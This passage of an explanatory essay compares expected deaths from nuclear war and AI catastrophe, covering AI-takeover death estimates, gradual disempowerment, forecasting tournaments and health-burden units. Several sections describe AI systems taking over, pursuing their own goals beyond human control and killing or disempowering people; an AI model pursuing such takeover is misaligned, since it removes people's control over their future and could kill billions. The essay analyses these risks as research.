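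Industrial growth could kill people as a side effect. If AI systems built factories and power plants as fast as physics allowed, they might boil the oceans or use up the biosphere for energy and materials. Greenblatt expects this to kill everyone unless the systems have some motive to prevent it.

AI systems might also actively want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounted to killing them. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so a system could end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely.

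The main reason to expect survivors is that keeping people alive would set an AI back very little. Greenblatt guesses that it would delay the industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A system that could eventually use the resources of many galaxies would lose well under a billionth of its potential gains from such a delay, so a very slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough for it to do so. That preference might not be enough to save the Earth, though, and people could end up living in a shelter on a planet with no oceans.

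That slight preference might come from training, or from trade if the AI system expected to meet aliens who cared about humans and would give it something in return for keeping them alive. Greenblatt also includes "acausal" trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other would respond. All of this is very speculative, and a slight preference might not be enough to keep humans alive. An impatient system might not accept even a month's delay. Rival systems in an industrial race might each be unable to make the sacrifice. Or a system might never act on the preference, as people and organizations often fail to do things they care about only a little.

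One reader, replying to the notes, accepts this reasoning but puts the chance that AI systems would care about humans even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader gives only about 1% to real concern for people left over from training, because developers who got enough right to produce it would probably have prevented a takeover too. The reader thinks a distorted version is more likely, such as a system that fills its computers with crude simulated humans who constantly praise it. Aliens would be little help unless they wanted humans in particular to survive, rather than being just as happy with a trillion contented beings of another kind.

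The estimate is more sensitive to this disagreement than to anything else. Greenblatt thinks a slight motive to spare people is about 85% likely and would be enough about 80% of the time, which gives people roughly a 70% chance of surviving the industrial expansion. Using the reader's 15% instead of 85% lowers that chance to 12%. No existing data can settle which figure is closer to the truth.

### How many people would a takeover kill?

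Given a takeover, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of this, and a wish to kill people for about 4. The takeover itself adds another 5% chance if industry hasn't already killed everyone. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

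or a little over 4 billion people. The takeovers that leave survivors would kill about 2.9 billion on average, more than most of the nuclear wars in Xia's table. If outcome B were a takeover on these terms instead of certain extinction, its break-even ratio with outcome A would fall from 21 to about 10.

Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates imply a similar toll. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of one, so a takeover would kill most humans about half the time. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sets of figures are informal guesses from people in the same small field. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort".

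The estimates also use unusually broad definitions of death and extinction. Greenblatt would count people as dead if an AI system rewired their brains without their consent so that they approved of it, even if they were still biologically alive. The estimates include any extinction that a takeover causes within the following 300 years.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how much the time limit matters. Its model treats extinction after a takeover as a separate risk, with a rate $m(s)$ at each moment $s$, so that humanity's chance of surviving until time $t$ is

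$$M(t) = e^{-\int_0^t m(s)\,ds}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the rate is always 1% a year. Humanity then has a 5% chance of dying out within five years, a 63% chance within a century and a 95% chance within 300 years. Someone using the forecasters' five-year window would probably record no extinction, while someone using Greenblatt's window would almost certainly record one. But an extinction in the third century would kill none of the people alive today unless medicine had greatly lengthened their lives.

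### Losing control without mass killing

People could lose control of their future without any AI system trying to seize it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did almost all the work, most people would lose their wages and then their power as customers. Governments could tax AI companies instead of citizens, so they would have less reason to listen to citizens, as already happens in some states that live on oil revenue. Companies and countries that insisted on keeping humans in charge would lose out to competitors that didn't.

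Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or even get richer, perhaps through state payments, but have less and less say in what happens. This could even reduce deaths, if crime fell and medicine improved, and the outcome would then look better than today's world by a simple count of deaths.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to survive even though the economy is wealthy. AI companies outbid them for land and energy, and suppliers stop producing food and other necessities that few humans can still pay for. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes people losing their jobs and then being unable to afford basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction.

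Deaths like these would be easy to miss. If an extra 1% of humanity died each year, 83 million more people would die in the first year, which is more than now die annually from all causes. Yet after five years the extra deaths would total only about 5% of humanity, half the forecasters' threshold for a global catastrophe. Many death certificates would presumably list hunger or illness as the cause, and few would mention AI.

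*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose their influence. The criticism seems fair, since millions of people who had just lost their livelihoods might vote or riot against the technology, and the industry needs a functioning society around it. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that AI would help governments predict and shut down unrest. Their answer is stronger for later stages, when governments have the systems in place, than for the years when people first lose their jobs.

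The same tools could let a small group rule permanently. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or change sides, but AI could replace them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as one side of a dilemma: an advanced AI system that ignores human goals might take over, but one that faithfully serves them would give whoever controls it unparalleled power. The death toll would depend on what the rulers wanted. Once they no longer needed people's labour, they might still feed everyone well, or they might kill anyone they considered useless.

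### Surveys that merge extinction with disempowerment

The most widely cited figures on AI extinction don't separate extinction from disempowerment. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two other versions of the question, one about losing control of AI and one about the next 100 years, used the same phrase. Yet the heading above the results and a table caption mention only extinction.

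The median answer to the general question was 5%. In expected deaths, that answer could mean any of the following.

| What the 5% refers to | Share of people who die | Expected deaths | Chance of outcome A with equal expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100% | 415 million | More than 100% |
| Takeover, on Greenblatt's estimate | 51% | 212 million | 53% |
| Takeover with survivors, on Greenblatt's estimate | 35% | 145 million | 36% |
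| Disempowerment without killing | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The AI risk amounts to more expected deaths than a certain outcome A if all the researchers had extinction in mind, but to none if they all meant disempowerment without killing. They presumably meant a mixture, but nobody can work out the proportions from their answers. The word "similarly" doesn't settle this, because each researcher had to decide how bad disempowerment must be to be grouped with extinction.

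Later writers often leave out half of the survey's question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the survey's mean answer as a 14.4% "extinction risk" within 100 years, although it adds that people define doom in different ways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the merged question for the audience at a Harvard event and got a mean of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The audience was not a random sample, and even with a perfect sample, answers to the merged question wouldn't show how many deaths people expected.

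Public statements have the same problem. Axios lists Evan Hubinger's and Geoffrey Hinton's estimates of the chance of extinction alongside one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include almost anything. A contributor to the gradual disempowerment research told Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre, that humanity could be "completely disempowered and go extinct", and said the chance of both together might be better than even.

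Grouping extinction with near-extinction distorts a count of deaths much less. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) defines its subject as events that kill all or almost all humans. The death tolls in those two cases might differ by less than 1%.

Two published figures for Christiano's estimate of the chance of AI doom are more than double his estimate of the chance that most people would die. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported 50% in 2023, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 46%. In Christiano's own breakdown, 46% was the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, including by creating a permanent dystopia. The chance that most people would die in that time was 20%. Christiano said this was fairly close to the share of humanity he expected to die, which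 implies about 1.7 billion expected deaths. Reading the 46% as a chance of extinction would give 3.8 billion. Nearly half of the 20% came from causes other than an AI takeover, such as wars that new technology had made more destructive, some of which could be nuclear.

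## How likely is each catastrophe?

A probability of doom means little without a defined event and period, as the two readings of Christiano's 46% show. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to specify both in advance for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked the same people nuclear and AI questions with the same thresholds and deadlines, so the answers are easier to compare than numbers from separate surveys and interviews.

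### The tournament of 2022

The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two, and 80 experts on the risks. From June to October they worked through 59 questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they started alone, moved into groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and later joined mixed groups. They could revise their forecasts along the way.

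The threshold for catastrophe was the 10% already mentioned, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000. Humanity would therefore count as extinct with 4,000 survivors, even though the RAND team thought a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the population.

The table gives each group's median forecast for the period to 2100. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's account of its results, the AI catastrophe figures from a companion piece it wrote with Rose Hadshar, and the AI extinction figures from Longterm Wiki's reference page *Forecasting Research Institute*.

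| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 2.0 |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. So even within one group, which danger is more likely depends on how many deaths are being considered.

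Dividing each extinction figure by the catastrophe figure above it gives a rough estimate of how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone. It is rough because the ratio of two medians isn't the median of the ratios. For nuclear war, the result is about 2% among superforecasters and 7% among experts. For AI, it is 18% and 25%. Both groups evidently expected a nuclear war to leave survivors, which the casualty models also predict.

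The domain experts rated both catastrophe and extinction as more likely from AI than from nuclear war. But nuclear specialists made the nuclear forecasts and AI specialists made the AI forecasts, so the difference may partly reflect who goes into each field. There were also only 13 nuclear specialists, though it is somewhat reassuring that 15 people who study existential risk in general gave similar nuclear forecasts. They put catastrophe at 7.24%, and the 14 of them who forecast extinction put it at 0.7%.

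Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also worried that the experts were unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of superforecasters. And 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed for months of debate about catastrophic risks were probably more worried than their colleagues, though nobody has measured by how much.

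### Four months of argument

On nuclear war, the forecasters couldn't agree where to start. No nuclear war has ever killed a tenth of humanity, so most of them took the historical rate to be zero. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Some applied a statistical rule of thumb, the rule of three, which says that if an event has not happened in $n$ trials, its true rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below $3/n$. For 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, the limit is

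$$3/77 \approx 3.9\%\text{ a year}$$

At that rate, the chance of at least one nuclear war by 2100 would be about 95%. The peaceful record since 1945 therefore rules out very little by itself. Some forecasters looked instead at near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, but they had to guess how close each one came to war.

The two groups were nevertheless fairly close on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that one would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and the nuclear experts gave 4.5%, although only four of them answered. Their estimates differed by a factor of two for catastrophe and seven for extinction. The institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. This fits what the teams wrote, since some members thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter and others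 doubted that even a global war would.

The gap was wider on AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share good arguments. Several participants blamed the format. One recalled that most of the dozen or so people on the team had anonymous usernames, and that replies often came more than a week later, when the original reasoning was already hard to remember.

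The format can't be the whole explanation, because a closer collaboration didn't produce agreement either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and worried forecasters looked together for questions whose answers would change their minds. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and the best short-term question they found was expected to narrow that gap by about one point. But for a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how soon things would go wrong and whether the harm would be existential.

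### Forecasts since 2022

The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its AI forecasts are old by the field's standards. A Lancet Commission later used them in counting healthy years of life.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, who make new forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The 2025 results were mostly about ordinary effects. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030. The institute left most questions about disaster to separate projects and later rounds.

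One of those later rounds ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used the tournament's definition of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk |
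|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | About 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | About 67% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the figure for 2100 is slightly lower than the 12% from the AI experts of 2022. The closeness of the two figures suggests that the 12% was not peculiar to one group. The small drop isn't evidence that experts have become less worried, because the panel has different members and the question is conditional.

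In the rapid scenario, the median expert put catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100, only 5 points above the figure for AI. Those 5 points would have to cover nuclear war, pandemics and everything else, whereas the 2022 estimates for nuclear war alone were 4% and 8%. Again, the difference between two medians may not match the median estimate for the remaining causes. Some panellists also thought AI was so connected to other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, so they may have counted some nuclear wars as AI catastrophes.

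The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Some forecasters expected such events to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

### Ord, Hubinger and Christiano

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a much higher probability for AI in *The Precipice* (2020), putting the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. An existential catastrophe can fall short of extinction, so these figures should be higher than extinction forecasts from someone with the same beliefs. Yet the tournament's nuclear experts gave extinction from nuclear war a probability 5.5 times as high as Ord's figure for all existential catastrophes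 from nuclear war.

Ord's ratio also stands out, because he rates AI as 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while both groups in the tournament rated AI extinction as only five or six times as likely as nuclear extinction. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave median estimates of 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI and 1% for extinction by nuclear war, also a ratio of five. The similarity of these ratios, 14 years apart, may be meaningful, or people who are unsure about two rare events may just tend to choose small round numbers for both.

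The warnings of autumn 2026 cover much shorter periods. Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, for example, covers ten years. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds that Hubinger thinks the risk from current systems is low and that the figure is conditional on a lack of proper safeguards. The overall probability would therefore be lower, by an amount that depends on how likely proper safeguards are.

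In November, Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave two estimates of the risk of an AI takeover. In a Toronto lecture reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano described "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", rising to roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

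| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from nuclear war | 100 years | 0.1% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, with development at full speed | 3 years | About 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% |

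Three of these estimates are about 10%, but they can't be compared directly because they cover periods of very different lengths. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, Ord's estimate comes to about 0.1% a year, Hubinger's to 1% and Christiano's to 10%. The risk would probably not be even, since most of it would come when AI systems first became able to take over.

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but the definition doesn't require any deaths. The subtitle of Wells's article, that AI will probably kill most of us, is a stronger claim. Greenblatt estimates that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, so a 50% chance of takeover would mean a 12.5% chance of extinction. Christiano and Hubinger may therefore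 disagree less than their numbers suggest, though Greenblatt counts extinction within 300 years and Hubinger within ten.

Christiano's estimate has changed a good deal since 2023, when he put the chance of takeover at 22%, with no three-year limit. Constantin reports that it changed partly because AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. The institute's panel had finished its forecasts in June, so they can't reflect any of this. Dividing these new AI estimates by the 2022 nuclear estimates would be unreliable, because any change in the ratio could come from when the estimates were made or who made them, rather than from the risks.

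### Is nuclear extinction far less likely than that?

Vasco Grilo, a researcher who has worked as a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, argued in 2024 that the tournament's forecasters massively overestimated the chance of nuclear extinction. He estimates it at $5.93 \times 10^{-12}$ a year, or about 1 in 170 billion. Converted to an annual rate, the superforecasters' median for 2050 is roughly 600,000 times his estimate, and the nuclear experts' median is roughly 7 million times his estimate.

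Grilo combines two estimates. One follows the steps by which a nuclear war might kill everyone:

$$0.0131 \times 0.0422 \times 10^{-6} \approx 5.53 \times 10^{-10}$$

The first factor is the yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, which Grilo took from the forecasting site Metaculus. The second is the chance that the war then leaves the world without enough food. To estimate this, he simulated a million wars of different sizes, using soot estimates that span those of the Los Alamos team and Toon's group. He assumed that people would share food and eat what they now feed to animals, so it would take about 84 million tonnes of soot to cause a worldwide shortage. The last factor is the chance that such a shortage leads to extinction.

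The other estimate comes from the history of war. Grilo took yearly deaths of combatants as a share of world population, doubled them to allow for civilians, and kept the deadliest tenth of the years. He fitted 111 types of probability distribution to this tail and calculated from each the chance of a year in which war kills everybody. The median of the 100 best fits was $6.36 \times 10^{-14}$. His final answer is the geometric mean of the two estimates:

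$$\sqrt{(5.53 \times 10^{-10}) \times (6.36 \times 10^{-14})} \approx 5.93 \times 10^{-12}$$

The historical half has serious problems because its curves must extrapolate from the deadliest year in the data, when war killed about 0.3% of humanity, to a war that kills everyone. Many curves fit the known years well but give very different estimates for deadlier ones. The *mean* of the same 100 fits is 0.132% a year, about 20 billion times the median. Greenblatt argued for a figure close to the mean because, if the data can't show which curve is right, a small chance that a high-risk curve is right should dominate the estimate. Grilo replied that the mean ignores all the low estimates, and that the high ones imply that an implausibly large share of wars that kill a tenth of humanity would go on to cause extinction.

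Past wars may also be the wrong evidence. Stephen Clare, whose earlier estimate Grilo was criticizing, conceded that it had been too high but argued that new weapons and globalization had changed how large a war can get. Another critic pointed out that the same method, applied to asteroid deaths over the past 200 years, would make an impact that killed a billion people look practically impossible, which geologists know from other evidence is wrong. Grilo answered that war deaths show no clear trend over six centuries, that the area nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has shrunk by almost 90% since 1962, and that recorded asteroid deaths fall much further short of extinction than recorded war deaths do. These are fair replies, but none of the wars in the data caused a nuclear winter.

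The step-by-step estimate is more useful, though its last factor is weak. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so Grilo uses one in a million as the chance that a worldwide food shortage ends in extinction. But that is a species' chance of dying out in an average year, and the chance could be very different in a year of global famine. Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on nuclear winter, guessed a 0.001% to 0.01% chance of extinction in the worst soot scenario. With Oman's upper figure, the first calculation gives about $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$ a year, still about 65 times lower than the superforecasters' estimate. So Grilo is probably right that the tournament's extinction figures are too high, but the case that they are hundreds of thousands of times too high is much weaker.

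The argument hardly changes the estimated chance of a nuclear *catastrophe*. Multiplying Grilo's first two factors gives a 0.055% chance each year of a nuclear war that leaves the world short of food. At that rate, the chance by 2100 is about 4%, which happens to match the superforecasters' median for a nuclear catastrophe. The two events aren't identical, but Grilo and the superforecasters seem to disagree mainly about whether anyone would survive the famine.

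Grilo puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 0.001% a year, 1.7 million times his nuclear figure, and concludes that anyone trying to prevent extinction should work on AI. But the two figures come from very different methods. He got the nuclear one by fitting curves to past deaths. For the other, he treats AI as something like a new competing species, takes the extinction rate for mammals, one in a million a year, and raises it tenfold by judgement. Hubinger would also find the AI figure absurdly low, since it comes to 0.01% over a decade.

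### Can anyone test these numbers?

Scribner writes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill everyone. Hinton, who recently put them at between 10% and 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". There are no past cases to count, and nobody would be left to check the forecast if the event happened. The same is true of nuclear extinction, although nuclear forecasters can at least draw on physical models and a record of near misses.

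In the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds (1 in so many) instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected a smaller one among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. That is plausible, but as one reader replied, a much smaller effect could still change an expert's estimate by a factor of a thousand. The nuclear and AI catastrophe forecasts, which run from 2% to 12%, are probably more robust than the extinction forecasts, some of which are below one in a thousand.

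Defenders of the forecasts reply that researchers can test the forecasters on questions that resolve sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters much more so. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to advances that then happened, while experts had given 24.6%. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk less weight, but only a moderate one, because someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

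More questions resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long run (*What did forecasters get right and wrong* sets out the plan). But the most and least worried participants gave similar answers to many of the short-term questions, so the results on those questions won't show which group is right about 2100.

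The institute also tried to assess forecasters without waiting to see what happened. It asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, and paid bonuses to people who did this well and wrote persuasive arguments. Those who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Their accuracy shows that they understood the other participants, which may go along with good judgement in general, but the participants could all be wrong about the risks.

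A government dividing its budget between nuclear and AI risks acts on some view of how likely they are, even if no official writes it down. Refusing to use a number because it can't be tested leaves that view unstated, and often amounts to treating the risk as zero. This justifies making estimates, but not treating them as precise.

Short-dated forecasts are easier to check, but surviving the period proves less than people might expect. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true risk of takeover in the next year is 10% or 1%. If the year passes without one, the probability that the higher figure was right becomes

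$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.99} \approx 48\%$$

down from 50%. Christiano's coin flip over three years is a bolder forecast. Against a rival forecast of 3%, three quiet years would cut the same person's belief in it from 50% to 34%. But it applies only if companies develop AI as fast as they can, so a slowdown would leave it untested.

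## Can suffering and death be measured in one unit?

Expected harm depends on both the probability of each outcome, which forecasts estimate, and how bad that outcome would be. A count of deaths doesn't fully measure how bad an outcome is, because a survivor with terrible burns scores the same as someone the war didn't harm. Health economists and wellbeing researchers have developed three units that combine the length and quality of a life, so that suffering and death can be added together. But the amount of suffering that equals one death differs between the units.

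Two hypothetical people, Ana and Ben, illustrate the disagreement. Both are 30 and healthy, and each would live to 70 without a war. A nuclear war kills Ana. Ben survives and still lives to 70, but he spends those 40 years with severe untreated burns, constant hunger and grief for the family he lost.

### DALYs: which person is healthier?

A disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) is one lost year of healthy life. It is the main unit of the Global Burden of Disease study, a continuing audit of the world's health, and a Lancet Commission has used it to compare global threats. The GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, add two quantities:

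$$\text{DALYs} = \text{years of life lost} + \text{years lived with disability}$$

For each death, the years of life lost are the standard life expectancy at that age. For each illness or injury, the years lived with disability are the time people spend with it, multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). Ana's death therefore costs 40 DALYs. (The real study uses a longer standard lifespan for everybody, which would add years to both Ana's total and Ben's.)

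Ben's total depends on the weights. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) estimated them from surveys of about 61,000 people. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people with different conditions and said which person was healthier. Two conditions are presumably about equally bad if respondents split evenly, and further apart the more respondents agree. A statistical model turns these splits into distances between conditions.

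The distances alone don't show where death belongs on the scale, so the researchers asked some respondents to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness. These answers matter most for weighing suffering against death, but they are the weakest part of the data. In the newer European surveys, many people seemed to answer this question at random, so Salomon and colleagues relied on a small number of answers from an earlier web survey, in which 93% of respondents had higher education.

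The weights can also change a lot with the wording. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after the researchers added to its description that the person has trouble communicating and relating to others.

For Ben, the relevant weights are 0.455 for severe long-term burns without treatment (0.135 with treatment) and 0.128 for severe wasting. Grief has no weight, because DALYs measure lost health rather than lost welfare. The nearest substitute is moderate depression, at 0.396. The weight for wasting looks too low for decades of hunger, since the weight for severe neck pain is 0.229.

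The study combines several conditions in one person by multiplying together the health each one leaves:

$$1 - (1 - 0.455)(1 - 0.128)(1 - 0.396) \approx 0.71$$

Over 40 years this comes to 28.5 DALYs, so Ben loses about 71% as much as Ana. If his grief never became depression, he would lose 21 DALYs.

This method can't represent a state worse than death. No weight can exceed 1, and the highest in the study is 0.778, for acute schizophrenia. Adding more conditions only brings the combined weight closer to 1. Someone in such agony that they would rather die still counts as having a little health left, so every extra year of that life counts as a gain. If a regime tortured everybody for 40 years, the total in DALYs would be lower than if it had killed them all at the start.

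### QALYs: how many years would you give up?

A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) measures health gained rather than health lost. A year in full health counts as 1, and being dead counts as 0. The weights for other states of health usually come from the time trade-off method. An interviewer asks someone to imagine ten years in a certain state of health, followed by death, and then offers fewer years in full health instead. If four healthy years seem just as good as the ten, the state gets a weight of 0.4.

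Some states are so bad that people would rather be dead, so no number of healthy years is small enough to match time spent in them. One solution is to put ten healthy years before ten years in the bad state. These healthy years are the "lead time" in the title of *A comparison of alternative variants of the lead and lag time TTO* (2012). Someone who thinks all twenty years together are as good as four healthy ones values the bad state at −0.6, because the ten bad years cancel six healthy ones.

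The United Kingdom has a new set of these values. Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, interviewed a representative sample of adults about 102 health states. The states come from a questionnaire with five levels of difficulty in each of five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. This gives 3,125 possible states, and a model estimates the values of those that nobody rated. According to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary of the study, 1,200 people took part and the worst possible state has a value of −0.567. Its value in the set from the 1990s was −0.594.

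The questionnaire doesn't ask about hunger or bereavement, so they would affect Ben's score only through things like pain and depression. In *EQ-5D population norms for England*, people who described their own health as very bad had an average value of 0.243. If Ben's value is the same, he loses 0.757 QALYs a year compared with full health, or 30.3 in total, which is close to the result in DALYs. But if he is in the worst state on the questionnaire, he loses 1.567 a year, or 62.7 in total. Ana loses 40 by dying, so surviving can be much worse than dying when harm is measured in QALYs.

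The interview also cannot record a value below −1, the score given by someone who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the bad state. Someone who would have given up fifty years gets the same score.

A new survey can also change how much length of life counts relative to quality of life. NICE, the body that judges which treatments are good value for England's health service, plans to adopt values from one such survey and commissioned a test of them on 39 past decisions. The new values raised the total QALYs in every appraisal because years in poor health counted for more. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports that the cost of gaining one QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs. It rose by a median of 59% for drugs that make other patients feel better without extending their lives. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), an announcement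 from a society of health economists, adds that the second group's QALY gains shrank by 37.5%. The drugs' effects on patients were the same under the old and new values. In a count of war casualties, the same change would move weight from injured survivors to the dead.

### WELLBYs and the neutral point

DALYs and QALYs rely largely on people imagining conditions they may never have had. A wellbeing-adjusted life-year (WELLBY) is based on people's ratings of their satisfaction with their own lives, from 0 to 10. One WELLBY is one point on that scale for one person for one year. *To WELLBY or not to WELLBY?* (Happier Lives Institute, 2022) counts moving someone from 3 to 5 for half a year as 1 WELLBY, the same as moving them from 3 to 4 for a whole year. The institute, which promotes the unit, argues that WELLBYs capture freedom, loneliness and discrimination as well as health.

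The scale makes it easy to compare two lives. Suppose Ana and Ben would both have rated their lives at 5.5, roughly the world average, but Ben's rating falls to 2 for 40 years. He loses 3.5 points a year, or 140 WELLBYs in total.

Ana has no rating after she dies, so her loss depends on what number is equivalent to not existing. This is the neutral point, $N$. If a person would have lived $L$ more years at a satisfaction of $W$, then

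$$\text{cost of a death} = (W - N) \times L$$

The institute's example, in which extending the life of someone at 7 by a year gains 7 WELLBYs, implicitly assumes that $N$ is 0. A fuller version of the formula discounts later years and adds the grief of people left behind. Oddly, this grief adds to the harm of a nuclear war with survivors but not to the harm of extinction, which leaves nobody to grieve. Including grief also makes double counting easy. Ben's grief for Ana belongs in her total or his, but not both.

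| Unit | Ana's loss | Ben's loss | Ben's loss ÷ Ana's |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALYs | 40 | 28.5 | 0.71 |
| QALYs, Ben at the average for very bad health | 40 | 30.3 | 0.76 |
| QALYs, Ben in the worst state | 40 | 62.7 | 1.6 |
| WELLBYs, neutral point 0 | 220 | 140 | 0.64 |
| WELLBYs, neutral point 2 | 140 | 140 | 1 |
| WELLBYs, neutral point 5 | 20 | 140 | 7 |

Moving the neutral point changes nothing for Ben, but moving it from 2 to 5 reduces the loss from Ana's death to one-seventh of what it was. The effect is large because her satisfaction of 5.5 is close to 5. In *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, Dupret and Plant (2026) use a happier person, at 7 with 30 years left, and the same change reduces the loss from that death from 150 WELLBYs to 60.

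Surveys haven't settled where the neutral point is. Dupret and Plant collected eight estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. The lowest comes from 70 people in Ghana and Kenya, who were asked at what level life is worse than dying. In Britain, on average, 79 people put the point where life is no longer worth living at 1.26, while 128 people put the point where satisfaction balances dissatisfaction at 5.30. The highest estimate comes from asking for the lowest level at which it would be acceptable to live another year. These questions are about different things, so differing answers aren't surprising.

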